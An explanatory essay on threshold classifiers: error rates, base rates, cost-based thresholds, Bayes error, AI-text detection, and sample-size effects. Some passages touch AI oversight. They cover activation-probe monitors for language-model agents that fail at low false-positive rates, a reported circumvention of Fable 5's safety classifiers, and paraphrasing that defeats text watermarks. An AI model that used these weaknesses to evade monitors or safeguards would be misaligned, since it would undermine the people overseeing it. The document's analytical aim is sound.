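# Why Threshold Classifiers Make Errors, Why Small Training Sets Make Them Worse, and How to Detect Drift

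## How a threshold detector works and how its errors are counted

A threshold classifier gives each case a score and flags the case if the score reaches a fixed cut-off, the threshold. Much medical screening works this way, and so does software that detects intruders on a computer network. A more recent use is monitoring language models, where the detector is often a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its output).

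Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who scores a child on a behaviour checklist and diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder if the total is 10 or higher. The total is the score and 10 is the threshold. If some children with the disorder score 8 and some without it score 12, the rule misses the first group and wrongly diagnoses the second. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off mathematically. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* traces the theory to engineers and mathematicians of the 1950s who studied signals in noisy communication channels. Psychologists then adopted it for experiments on perception, and doctors and baggage screeners adopted it later.

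Whatever the field, call the class sought "harmful" and everything else "benign". The detector can flag a harmful case (a true positive) or a benign one (a false positive). It can also pass over a harmful case (a miss, or false negative) or a benign one (a true negative). Counts of these four outcomes depend on how many cases came in, so people usually work with rates:

- The **false-positive rate** is the share of benign cases that the detector flags.
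- The **miss rate** is the share of harmful cases that it does not flag. **Recall** is one minus the miss rate.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all cases that are harmful.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

The false-positive rate is the fraction of benign cases that the detector flags, while precision is the fraction of flagged cases that are not benign. The two can differ greatly, as the arithmetic below shows.

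### Two overlapping curves

Suppose that the scores of benign cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of harmful cases have the same spread around a mean of 2. These are the curves that Stanislaw and Todorov draw to explain the theory. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. At a threshold t, the two error rates are then

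false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate = Φ(t − 2)

At t = 1, halfway between the means, the false-positive rate and the miss rate are both 15.9%. Stanislaw and Todorov use a lower threshold, 0.5, which raises recall to 93.3% but flags 30.9% of the benign cases. Someone who has to read every flagged case may want a false-positive rate of only 1%. That requires a threshold of 2.326, which raises the miss rate to 62.8% even though the score itself hasn't changed.

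Each pair of false-positive rate and recall is an operating point. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it (AUROC) is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. For the two score curves here, the AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, regardless of which threshold the detector uses.

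Stanislaw and Todorov consider this separation between the quality of the score and the position of the threshold to be the theory's main contribution to psychology. They recall that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America disturbed his colleagues by pointing out that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the explanation was that radiologists used different thresholds. Two radiologists who are equally good at telling tumours from harmless shadows will disagree about borderline films if one needs less evidence to report a tumour.

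The same property also gives AUROC a weakness, because it averages recall over all false-positive rates, including many that no one would accept in practice. A second detector might have harmful scores with mean 1.58 and standard deviation 0.5, and a third might have harmful scores with mean 3.16 and standard deviation 2, with the benign scores unchanged. All three detectors have an AUROC of 0.92, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the original has a recall of 37%, the second 7% and the third 66%.

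The same gap appears in monitors for language models. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) audits activation monitors for language-model agents in four settings and finds high AUROC but poor detection at low false-positive rates. In a replication on SuiteCRM, a customer-records program, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but the audit had too few independent cases to certify any finite threshold, so every controller meant to work at the 5% or 10% level abstained. The paper argues that ranking examples well does not guarantee a usable operating point, though it does not claim that such monitors fail everywhere.

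The builders of a real detector don't know the two curves, so they have to estimate everything from labelled cases, meaning cases whose true class someone has established. They need three separate samples: a training set to learn the score, a calibration set to place the threshold, and a test set to measure the errors at that threshold. For a 1% false-positive rate, they might score 10,000 benign calibration cases and choose the threshold that 100 of them reach, which would be near 2.326 for the curves above. They keep the samples separate because a score or threshold always fits the cases that produced it a little too well, so error rates measured on those cases look lower than they will be on new ones.

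### What rarity does to a flag

So far the number of harmful cases has played no part. Now let prevalence be 1%. Among 100,000 cases there are 1,000 harmful and 99,000 benign. With the threshold at 2.326 the detector flags 372 of the harmful cases and 990 of the benign ones. Only 27% of its 1,362 flags are correct, even though it flags just 1% of benign cases. In general,

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

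With the same threshold and the same two error rates, the detector has a precision of 97% if half of all cases are harmful, about 81% if a tenth are, and under 4% if one in a thousand is. A laboratory that tests on equal numbers of harmful and benign cases will therefore find that nearly all flags are correct, even if most of the flags users see are wrong because harmful cases are rare in practice.

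Overall accuracy is even less helpful. At 1% prevalence, the detector with threshold 2.326 classifies about 98.4% of cases correctly, which is lower than the roughly 99% achieved by a detector that never flags anything.

The base-rate fallacy is treating a low false-positive rate as the chance that a flag is wrong. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate on both sick and healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that the 1% of them who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do.

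Axelsson applied the calculation to computer security. He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, which produces about a million audit records a day and has perhaps two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The prevalence is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even a detector with perfect recall needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its flags to be genuine. At the same false-positive rate, a recall of 70% lowers precision to 58%. Even with perfect recall, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a precision of only about 2%.

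In this calculation, the false-positive rate affects precision much more than recall does, because the false-positive rate is multiplied by the benign share, 0.99998, and recall is multiplied by the tiny harmful share. Raising recall from 70% to 100% increases precision by eight points, while a tenfold change in the false-positive rate changes it far more.

Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to show how much precision a user needs, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations and mills. These suggested to him that most people have stopped trusting a device by the time half of its warnings are false. He compared the published results of his day with that standard. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, which would leave between one flag in ten and one in a thousand correct. A few came close to the requirement, including the best entrant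 in an evaluation that Lincoln Labs ran for the US defence research agency DARPA.

In the DARPA evaluation, recall fell sharply on new kinds of attack, but the false-positive rate did not rise. Axelsson suspected that this was because the evaluators had varied the attacks between training and test data but kept the benign background traffic much the same, so the evaluation never tested how the detectors handled unfamiliar benign traffic. His own figures are also uncertain because, as he acknowledged, they rely on an assumed prevalence. The conclusion would hold even if that assumption were fairly far off. With ten times as many intrusions as he assumed, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean that more than four in five flags were false.

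Counting errors also requires choosing a unit. Axelsson grouped ten audit records into one event, which gave him 100,000 events a day. For language-model agents, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that users bear the burden of false positives per task, whereas datasets often count them per row. For example, if a monitor has a 1% false-positive rate per step and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 39% of benign 50-step tasks.

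### Where to put the threshold

If a false positive and a miss each have a known cost, the best threshold follows from a short derivation. Take a case with score x. Flagging it is a mistake if the case is benign, and leaving it alone is a mistake if the case is harmful. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice on average when

P(harmful | x) × cost of a miss > P(benign | x) × cost of a false positive

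Bayes' rule splits the odds that the case is harmful into two factors. One is the ratio of harmful to benign cases in the population. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the harmful curve at x divided by the height of the benign curve at x. Rearranging gives the cost rule: flag the case when

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false positive × benign share) / (cost of a miss × harmful share)

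For the two curves, the likelihood ratio at score x is e^(2x − 2), which equals 1 at the midpoint and about 14 at x = 2.326. Because the ratio always increases with x, a cut-off on the ratio is also a cut-off on the score. Landy derives the conversion from one to the other, which here reduces to t = 1 + ½ ln(R), where t is the score cut-off and R is the right-hand side of the cost rule.

Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive and prevalence is 1%. Then R = (1 × 0.99) / (20 × 0.01) = 4.95, and the threshold is 1.80. If each false positive counts as one unit of loss, the alternatives compare as follows for 100,000 cases.

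| Threshold | Benign cases flagged | Harmful cases missed | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30,545 | 67 | 3% | 31,885 |
| 1 | 15,707 | 159 | 5% | 18,887 |
| 1.80 | 3,557 | 421 | 14% | 11,977 |
| 2.326 | 990 | 628 | 27% | 13,550 |
| 3.30 | 48 | 903 | 67% | 18,108 |
| none flagged | 0 | 1,000 | – | 20,000 |

The threshold with the lowest total cost has a precision of only 14%, and a case that just reaches it has one chance in 21 of being harmful. Its precision is this low because missing a harmful case is counted as much worse than raising a false alarm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of credit cards, where it can be rational to refuse a large transaction that is most likely legitimate, because the loss from fraud would be much bigger than the annoyance to a customer.

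Software does not make this choice by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that the default threshold, an estimated probability of 0.5, is most likely not optimal for the task. In the example, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 3.30, the fifth row of the table. This threshold gives the fewest total errors, 951, but misses 90% of the harmful cases.

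An error in the assumed prevalence can do as much damage in the other direction, by making the threshold too low. If someone keeps the 20-to-1 costs but takes prevalence from a test set with equal numbers in each class, the threshold falls to −0.5 and the detector flags 69% of benign cases.

Costs are easy to get wrong too. Elkan criticizes a table of costs that came with a well-known set of German loan applications, the same data that scikit-learn uses for its illustration. The table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank ends up with the same money either way. The cost rule should use the difference in cost between the wrong action and the right one on the same case. On that reading, the mistake doesn't change the threshold, because the rule uses only differences, but it makes the total costs wrong.

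Many organisations cannot quantify the harm of a miss, so they set a limit on one error rate and make the other as low as they can. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach, and the threshold of 2.326 is an example. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested it on posts about strikes from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, where censors remove many of the posts that report real strikes. Five standard classifiers, built to minimise total errors, missed between 67% and 100% of the real reports. Versions of the same classifiers with a 20% limit on the miss rate missed between 15% and 20%.

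The best threshold under a limit on the false-positive rate also does not depend on prevalence, which censorship had distorted by an unknown amount. But the limit still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false positive, even when someone sets it by habit. At 1% prevalence, a 1% false-positive rate on the two curves is the best choice only if a miss is about seven times as bad as a false positive.

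Landy describes airport baggage screeners, for whom the rarity of bombs is a reason to set a high threshold and the harm from missing one is a reason to set a low threshold. In experiments, observers who set thresholds by judgement usually move them in the right direction when prevalence or the harm from errors changes, but not as far as the rule requires.

### Where the errors come from

The two-curve detector makes errors only because its curves overlap. With equal classes and equal costs, no threshold can bring the error rate below 15.9%, so reducing it further would require a score that moves the curves further apart. Real detectors have two more sources of error. First, their builders learn the score and set the threshold from a limited number of labelled examples, and with few examples both can be far from the best available. Second, the data can change after deployment, which is called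 drift. If the mean of the harmful scores fell from 2 to 1.5, a threshold of 2.326 would still flag 1% of benign cases, but the miss rate would rise from 63% to 80%.

A miss rate can rise because the threshold has changed or because the detector has become less able to tell the two classes apart, and the miss rate alone doesn't show which. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory quality inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as the workday goes on. Usually the inspectors have changed their threshold rather than become worse at spotting faults, and the remedies that work for a changed threshold would fail if their ability had declined.

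## Errors that no detector can avoid because the classes overlap

In the two-curve example, when harmful and benign cases are equally common, a case with a score of exactly 1 is as likely to be harmful as benign. A detector gets half of these cases wrong whether it flags them or lets them through. Better software would not help, because the score contains no other information that could separate the harmful cases from the benign ones.

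The **Bayes error** is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve using the given features, which are the information the detector has about a case. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the standard formula. Let η(x) be the probability that a case with features x is harmful. The best possible classifier picks the more likely class, so it is wrong with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all cases.

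For the two curves, the Bayes error is 15.9% when the classes are equally common. At 1% prevalence it drops to 0.95%, even though the detector that reaches it misses nine in ten harmful cases. The Bayes error combines both kinds of mistake and changes with prevalence, so a limit on the false-positive rate and the miss rate themselves is also useful.

### A lower limit on the two error rates

The limit depends on the total variation distance between the classes, which is the largest difference between the share of harmful cases and the share of benign cases that fall in any one set of feature values. The distance is 0 if the classes are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For the two curves, the set with the largest difference is all scores above 1. It contains 84.13% of the harmful cases and 15.87% of the benign ones, so the distance is 0.683.

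Now let A be the set of feature values that some detector flags. Write H(A) for the share of harmful cases in A and B(A) for the share of benign cases in A. Then

false-positive rate + miss rate = B(A) + 1 − H(A) = 1 − [H(A) − B(A)] ≥ 1 − total variation distance

The last step holds because the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, attribute the bound to the statistician Lucien Le Cam and note that there is always a detector that reaches it.

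In the example, the two error rates must add up to at least 31.7%. A threshold of 1 achieves this minimum, with each rate at 15.9%. The sum is 37.5% at a threshold of 0.5 and 63.8% at a threshold of 2.326.

The bound does not give the lowest possible miss rate at a particular false-positive rate. By the **Neyman–Pearson lemma**, among all detectors whose false-positive rate is at most some limit, the one with the lowest miss rate flags the cases whose likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off k, chosen so that the false-positive rate equals the limit.

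To see why, compare this detector with any other that stays within the same limit. Let G be the share of all benign cases that only the likelihood-ratio detector flags, and L the share that only the other detector flags. G is at least as large as L because the other detector's false-positive rate is no higher. Where only the likelihood-ratio detector flags, the harmful curve is more than k times as high as the benign curve, so these flags catch a share of at least k × G of all harmful cases. Where only the other detector flags, the harmful curve is at most k times as high, so these flags catch a share of at most k × L. Since k × L is no larger than k × G, the other detector cannot catch more harmful cases overall.

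For these two curves, setting a cut-off on the score is the same as setting one on the likelihood ratio, so no detector that uses only this score can keep its false-positive rate at 1% and miss fewer than 62.8% of the harmful cases. The cost rule also sets a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, so it too gives one of the best available detectors.

### Do statistical detectors always misclassify?

It is tempting to conclude that any statistical detector must always misclassify. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

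1. A detector treats all cases with the same features alike.
2. Some features occur in both classes.
3. Whatever verdict the detector gives on those features, it will be wrong about some cases.
4. Therefore every statistical detector flags some benign cases and misses some harmful ones.

A designer cannot avoid these errors by making the verdict random. A detector that flags a random half of the cases with a score of 1 still gets about half of them wrong.

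Sometimes no features occur in both classes, and the Bayes error is then zero. For example, a program that separates even from odd numbers by their last digit never errs. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) shows that the Bayes error for detecting AI-written text would be zero only if every text that one source could produce were impossible for the other.

No finite sample can prove that two classes do not overlap. A detector with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of making no mistakes on n independent cases. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a detector that makes no mistakes could still plausibly have an error rate as high as 3/n. The research organisation Epoch AI tested three detectors of AI-written text on 495 passages by human authors, and two flagged none. If the passages were independent, the true false-positive rate of either detector could still plausibly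 be as high as 0.6%. But the passages came from only 99 authors, five from each. If a detector tends to judge all of one author's passages alike, the sample is closer to 99 independent cases, and the limit rises to 3%.

Even when the classes overlap, the argument's conclusion is too strong, because the bound applies to the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate, and either rate can be zero. A detector can avoid all false positives by flagging nothing, or all misses by flagging everything. With the two normal curves, only these useless detectors bring either rate to zero, because both curves extend over every possible score. With other distributions, a useful detector can also do so. If benign scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and harmful scores evenly between 1 and 3, a threshold just above 2 flags no benign cases and still catches about half of the harmful ones.

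The word "always" is also too strong for small numbers of cases. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of producing no false positives in 100 benign cases, but it will produce about 100 in a million benign cases. A more defensible claim is that a detector's false-positive and false-negative rates cannot both be zero when the classes overlap on the features it uses.

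### Wrong labels

A perfect detector can also appear to make mistakes, because people measure errors against labels and some labels are wrong. Ushio and colleagues describe classes that do not overlap but whose labels are wrong at random with a fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, a detector that is right about every case disagrees with about 5% of the labels, and no detector can do better except by luck.

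A few wrong labels distort measured recall much more when harmful cases are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 cases are harmful and labellers get 1% of each class wrong. They label 10 of the 1,000 harmful cases as benign and 990 of the 99,000 benign cases as harmful. A perfect detector flags the 1,000 harmful cases, 990 of which are labelled harmful. But 1,980 cases are labelled harmful in total, so the detector's measured recall is only 50%.

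Labels can also help estimate the Bayes error. If many people label each case, the share who call it harmful estimates η(x) and can be used in the formula above. With only one labeller per case, the share is always 0 or 1, so the estimated Bayes error is zero however much the classes overlap. Ushio and colleagues prove that, when each label is an independent draw from the true probabilities, the estimated Bayes error is never too high on average, and the shortfall shrinks as labellers are added.

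The estimate can still be too high if the labellers had a harder task than the classifier. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the estimated Bayes error was higher than the test error of an existing image classifier, which would be impossible if both figures concerned the same task. The estimate used labels from about 50 people per image, but they saw shrunken versions of the pictures, while the original labels effectively described the full-size ones.

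### What more evidence buys

The Bayes error depends on the features the detector uses, so it can fall when the detector has more information. Suppose the detector takes four readings of each case instead of one. Each reading follows the same two curves, and the random errors in the readings are independent. The average of the four still has a mean of 0 for benign cases and 2 for harmful ones, but its standard deviation is ½ instead of 1. A threshold of 1 is now two standard deviations from each mean, so both error rates fall from 15.9% to 2.3%.

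Independence is doing much of the work here. If every pair of readings has correlation ρ within each class, the variance of the average of n readings is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

With four readings and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, and the standard deviation is about 0.79. Each error rate then falls only to about 10%. More readings shrink the second term of the sum but not the first.

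| Readings averaged | Correlation | Each error rate at threshold 1 | Miss rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 10.3% | 42% |
| unlimited | 0.5 | 7.9% | 31% |

Readings are correlated when they share a source of error. When four radiologists read the same blurred film, the blur misleads all of them, so a second film would help more than a fifth opinion.

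A detector's error rates also depend on how it combines its readings. If it flags a case whenever any one of four independent readings reaches 1, it misses only 0.06% of the cases it should flag, but it also flags half of the benign ones. If it averages the four readings instead, both error rates are 2.3%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on university admissions essays written before ChatGPT's release and found very low false-positive rates per essay. The rates were higher per applicant, because each applicant submits several essays and any one of them could be wrongly flagged.

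### The dispute over AI-written text

The question of whether anyone can reliably detect AI-written text became a dispute about the same two points, the distance between the classes and the amount of evidence. Here the positive class is AI-written text, so a false positive is a human-written text that the detector flags.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, made the pessimistic case. Their starting point was the bound on the sum of the error rates. Writing TV for the total variation distance, recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV, and it can never exceed 1. The area under this highest possible ROC curve gives

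AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the distance between human and AI text is below 0.2, even the best detector has an AUROC under 0.7. Accusations of plagiarism need stricter standards. A detector can have a false-positive rate under 1% and a recall over 90% only if the distance is more than 0.89.

The formula holds for any two classes, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that better language models write more like people and so shrink the distance. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledged that the true distance is extremely difficult to measure, and they offered two partial tests. In one, larger networks came closer to an artificial language whose probabilities the researchers knew. In the other, they sorted the whole vocabulary of tokens (words or word fragments) into five groups, then compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. The distance fell as the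 models grew. But such a coarse grouping discards most of what distinguishes one text from another, and GPT-2 is very different from the models people use now.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the bound applies to a single sample. Someone checking whether a social-media account is a bot can collect many posts. If the posts are independent, the total variation distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows, however close the two sources are on a single post. The number of posts needed rises with the inverse square of the single-post distance. With a distance of 0.1, one sample allows an AUROC of at most about 0.6, but enough samples can bring it arbitrarily close to 1. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it had two independent passages instead of one.

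They also extended the result to dependent samples, though more samples are then needed. The extension assumes that the text divides into independent groups. If the same dependence runs through all the text, as in the last row of the table above, adding more text eventually stops helping.

The two results are compatible, as Schnell points out. One describes what happens as the sources become more alike, and the other describes how more evidence helps to tell them apart while some difference remains. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, argued that the impossibility result was too pessimistic because it ignored length and repeated samples. That criticism is fair for the social-media account, but it has less force for a teacher with a single essay, who can't ask for 50 more from the same source.

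An author who wants to avoid detection can also reduce the distance. Sadasivan and colleagues had one model repeatedly paraphrase passages containing a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the original model adds to its text. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Chakraborty and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced detection by about 15%, though longer passages were still easier to detect than shorter ones.

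### Measured error rates for AI-written text

Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. Several early detectors relied on how predictable the wording was to a language model, and people writing in a second language often use predictable wording too. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average rate fell to 11.6%, so AI editing made the detectors less likely to flag the essays.

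By 2025 the best commercial detectors were much more accurate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago BFI brief on a study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports near-zero error rates for the commercial detector Pangram. Open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human texts. As the theory predicts, all three commercial detectors in the study lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. The news site The Decoder reports that Pangram's error rates still stayed below 1% on most short texts.

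Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the detectors on passages of about 500 words. Some prompts for the AI passages only named a topic, while others included five passages by a real author and asked the model to imitate the style.

| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed, simple prompt | AI text missed, imitation | Imitated scientific writing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
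| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 29% |

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these measurements. A later version of Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human-written documents, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose language model that the researchers only prompted to judge each text, flagged one. Both caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, and the human set excluded non-English text and documents of doubtful origin. Gemini also flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram had classed as human, but nobody could verify who had written them.

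Recall minus the false-positive rate cannot exceed the total variation distance between human and AI text. A recall of 97% with almost no false positives therefore means that the distance on this collection is about 0.97 or more, allowing for sampling error. That is above the 0.89 that Sadasivan and colleagues required for plagiarism cases. Their inequality is still correct, but the expected convergence of human and AI writing had not happened by late 2026, at least for English text from ordinary prompts.

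A high miss rate is only weak evidence that the classes overlap, because the detector may be poor. In Epoch's hardest test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated the scientific writing of real authors. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 imitations and GPTZero missed 12, and neither flagged any of the 165 human scientific passages. GPTZero therefore caught four more imitations than Pangram without any false positives, so overlap probably doesn't explain all of Pangram's misses.

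*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) gives a clearer example from Kazakh. One freely available English-trained detector flagged 81.4% of human passages as AI and tended to score human text above AI text. The researchers' own model, trained on Kazakh examples, had an AUROC of 0.998. The two classes were therefore almost separable, and the English detector's errors came from its training. Even the Kazakh model flagged 7.6% of human passages at its default threshold, so it still needed a better threshold.

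Detectors also make more errors in real use than on benchmarks. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its thresholds to flag 1% of human benchmark text, but measured higher false-positive rates on control pages from the web. Its method somewhat overstates those rates, because any AI-written text among the control pages counts as a false positive when flagged.

For edited text, the error rate depends on what counts as AI-written. In their benchmarks, Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after heavier editing than that, so the researchers did not score it on those documents. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found no false positives among research abstracts from 2013 to 2015.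 When human abstracts were edited with AI, Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These flags would be mistakes at a university that permits such editing but might be correct at one that forbids it.

### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

A working system makes some errors that are unavoidable because the classes overlap, some that its operator has chosen to accept, and some that better training could remove. Anthropic's safeguards for its language model Claude Fable 5 have all three kinds of error. The safeguards include safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model handles it instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

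Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with a biology classifier that blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this was intentional. The company expected many false positives but judged that using the model to develop a biological weapon could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

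The cybersecurity classifier became stricter before the biology one was relaxed. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June when the government lifted the controls, describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Even before this change, the company had set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably benign so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and had made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

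On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, and described benign uses in more detail with advice from internal and outside experts. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from these rules. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic expects some false positives to remain within the safety margin. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback because the company believes they can serve both good and harmful purposes.

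In the two-curve example, errors come from the operator's choice of threshold, poor training, and the overlap between the classes. Suppose an operator insists on missing no more than 1% of harmful requests. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible detector must then flag 62.8% of benign requests. Accepting a 5% miss rate would lower that to 36%, so about 27 points of the false-positive rate come from the operator's stricter limit. Now suppose poor training leaves the means of the two curves only 1.5 apart instead of 2. At a 1% miss rate, the detector flags 80% of benign requests, and better training could remove the extra 17 points. Whatever the threshold or training, the false-positive rate and miss rate add up to at least 31.7% because the curves overlap.

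Anthropic chose a broad launch setting, then rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier to try to remove avoidable errors. It also moved the classifier's boundary and published no false-positive or miss rate, so it is unclear how much of the 85% fall in fallbacks came from each change. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally" flag harmful and dual-use research requests, which leaves room for additional misses. The 85% figure also counts all fallbacks, including intended ones, so the fall in false positives may be different. If 100 of every 1,000 original fallbacks were intended and all of those remained, a fall to 150 would cut the unintended ones from 900 to 50, or by 94%.

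No amount of retraining on the text of requests would remove all the overlap, because a legitimate scientist and someone with harmful intentions could send the same request. Legitimate research can involve dangerous materials. For example, scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic plans to give verified professional biologists broader access. Verification adds evidence about the person, so it can reduce this overlap, but it won't necessarily remove it. Anthropic also cites US intelligence that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and scientists in those programmes might have genuine credentials.

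## How a small training set makes the learned score worse

The error rate of a learned detector is the sum of three parts:

- The **Bayes error** is there because the classes overlap on the given features.
- The **model-class error** is there because the builder considers only some of the possible rules, and the best of those may be worse than the best rule of all.
- The **estimation error** is there because the builder chooses a rule from a limited number of examples and so usually picks a slightly wrong one.

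The **excess error** is the classifier's error minus the Bayes error. It equals the model-class error plus the estimation error, and more training examples reduce only the estimation error.

Suppose high and low blood readings are both signs of illness. Healthy patients' readings are normally distributed around 0, while half of the sick patients have readings distributed normally around 3 and the other half around −3, all with a standard deviation of 1. If sick and healthy patients are equally common, a rule with two cut-offs, near −1.73 and 1.73, reaches the Bayes error of 9.3%. The best rule with a single cut-off gets 29.6% of patients wrong because it misses nearly all the sick patients on one side. The difference, about 20 percentage points, is the model-class error, and more training data would not reduce it.

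A richer class of rules would solve that problem, but it also gives the builder more to estimate from the same examples.

### Comparing a case with two averages

The effect of sample size is easiest to work out for the **nearest-means classifier**. It averages the benign training examples, averages the harmful ones, and assigns a new case to the class with the closer average.

Suppose each case has p features that vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Let δ be the distance between the true class means. A builder who knew those means could use the best score, which is a case's position along the line through them. With δ = 2, this score gives the two curves of the running example and a Bayes error of Φ(−δ/2), or 15.9%.

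In practice the builder must estimate each class's mean from n examples. The detector scores a case by its position along w, the difference between the two estimated means, so the error rate depends on how far apart the classes are and how widely the cases spread along w.

An average of n examples has a variance of 1/n in each feature, so the difference between two averages has a variance of 2/n. These errors are as likely to point one way as the other, so they leave the gap between the two classes' mean scores at δ² on average. But they do make w longer. Its squared length is about

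δ² + 2p/n

because each of the p features adds 2/n. The standard deviation of the scores within a class equals the length of w. Dividing the gap by that length gives the separation that the learned score achieves:

effective separation = δ² / √(δ² + 2p/n) = δ / √(1 + 2p/(nδ²))

The error rate with equally common classes is then

error ≈ Φ(−(δ/2) / √(1 + 2p/(nδ²)))

The approximation works best with many features. It leaves out the error in placing the threshold, which the estimated means also cause.

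With δ = 2, p = 100 and ten examples per class, the true difference between the classes contributes 4 to the squared length of w and the estimation errors contribute 20, so the learned direction is about 66 degrees from the right one. With 1,000 examples per class, the angle is about 13 degrees.

| Examples per class | Error, equal classes | Excess error | AUROC | Miss rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
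|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 18 points | 0.72 | 93% |
| 100 | 21% | 5 points | 0.88 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 16.5% | 0.6 points | 0.92 | 65% |
| unlimited | 15.9% | 0 | 0.92 | 63% |

The last column uses the correct threshold for each learned score. Even with that threshold, a detector trained on ten examples per class catches only 7% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 37% for the best possible detector.

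For a given δ, the error depends only on the ratio of features to examples. Ten features with ten examples per class give the same 21% error as 100 features with 100 examples per class. Adding 90 uninformative features to the first classifier, still with ten examples per class, raises its error from 21% to 34%, because each new feature adds an accidental difference between the two averages. *On Training Sample Size and Complexity of Artificial Neural Net Classifier* (Jain and Raudys, 1992) discusses this as the "peaking phenomenon", in which performance with a fixed number of examples improves at first as features are added and later gets worse.

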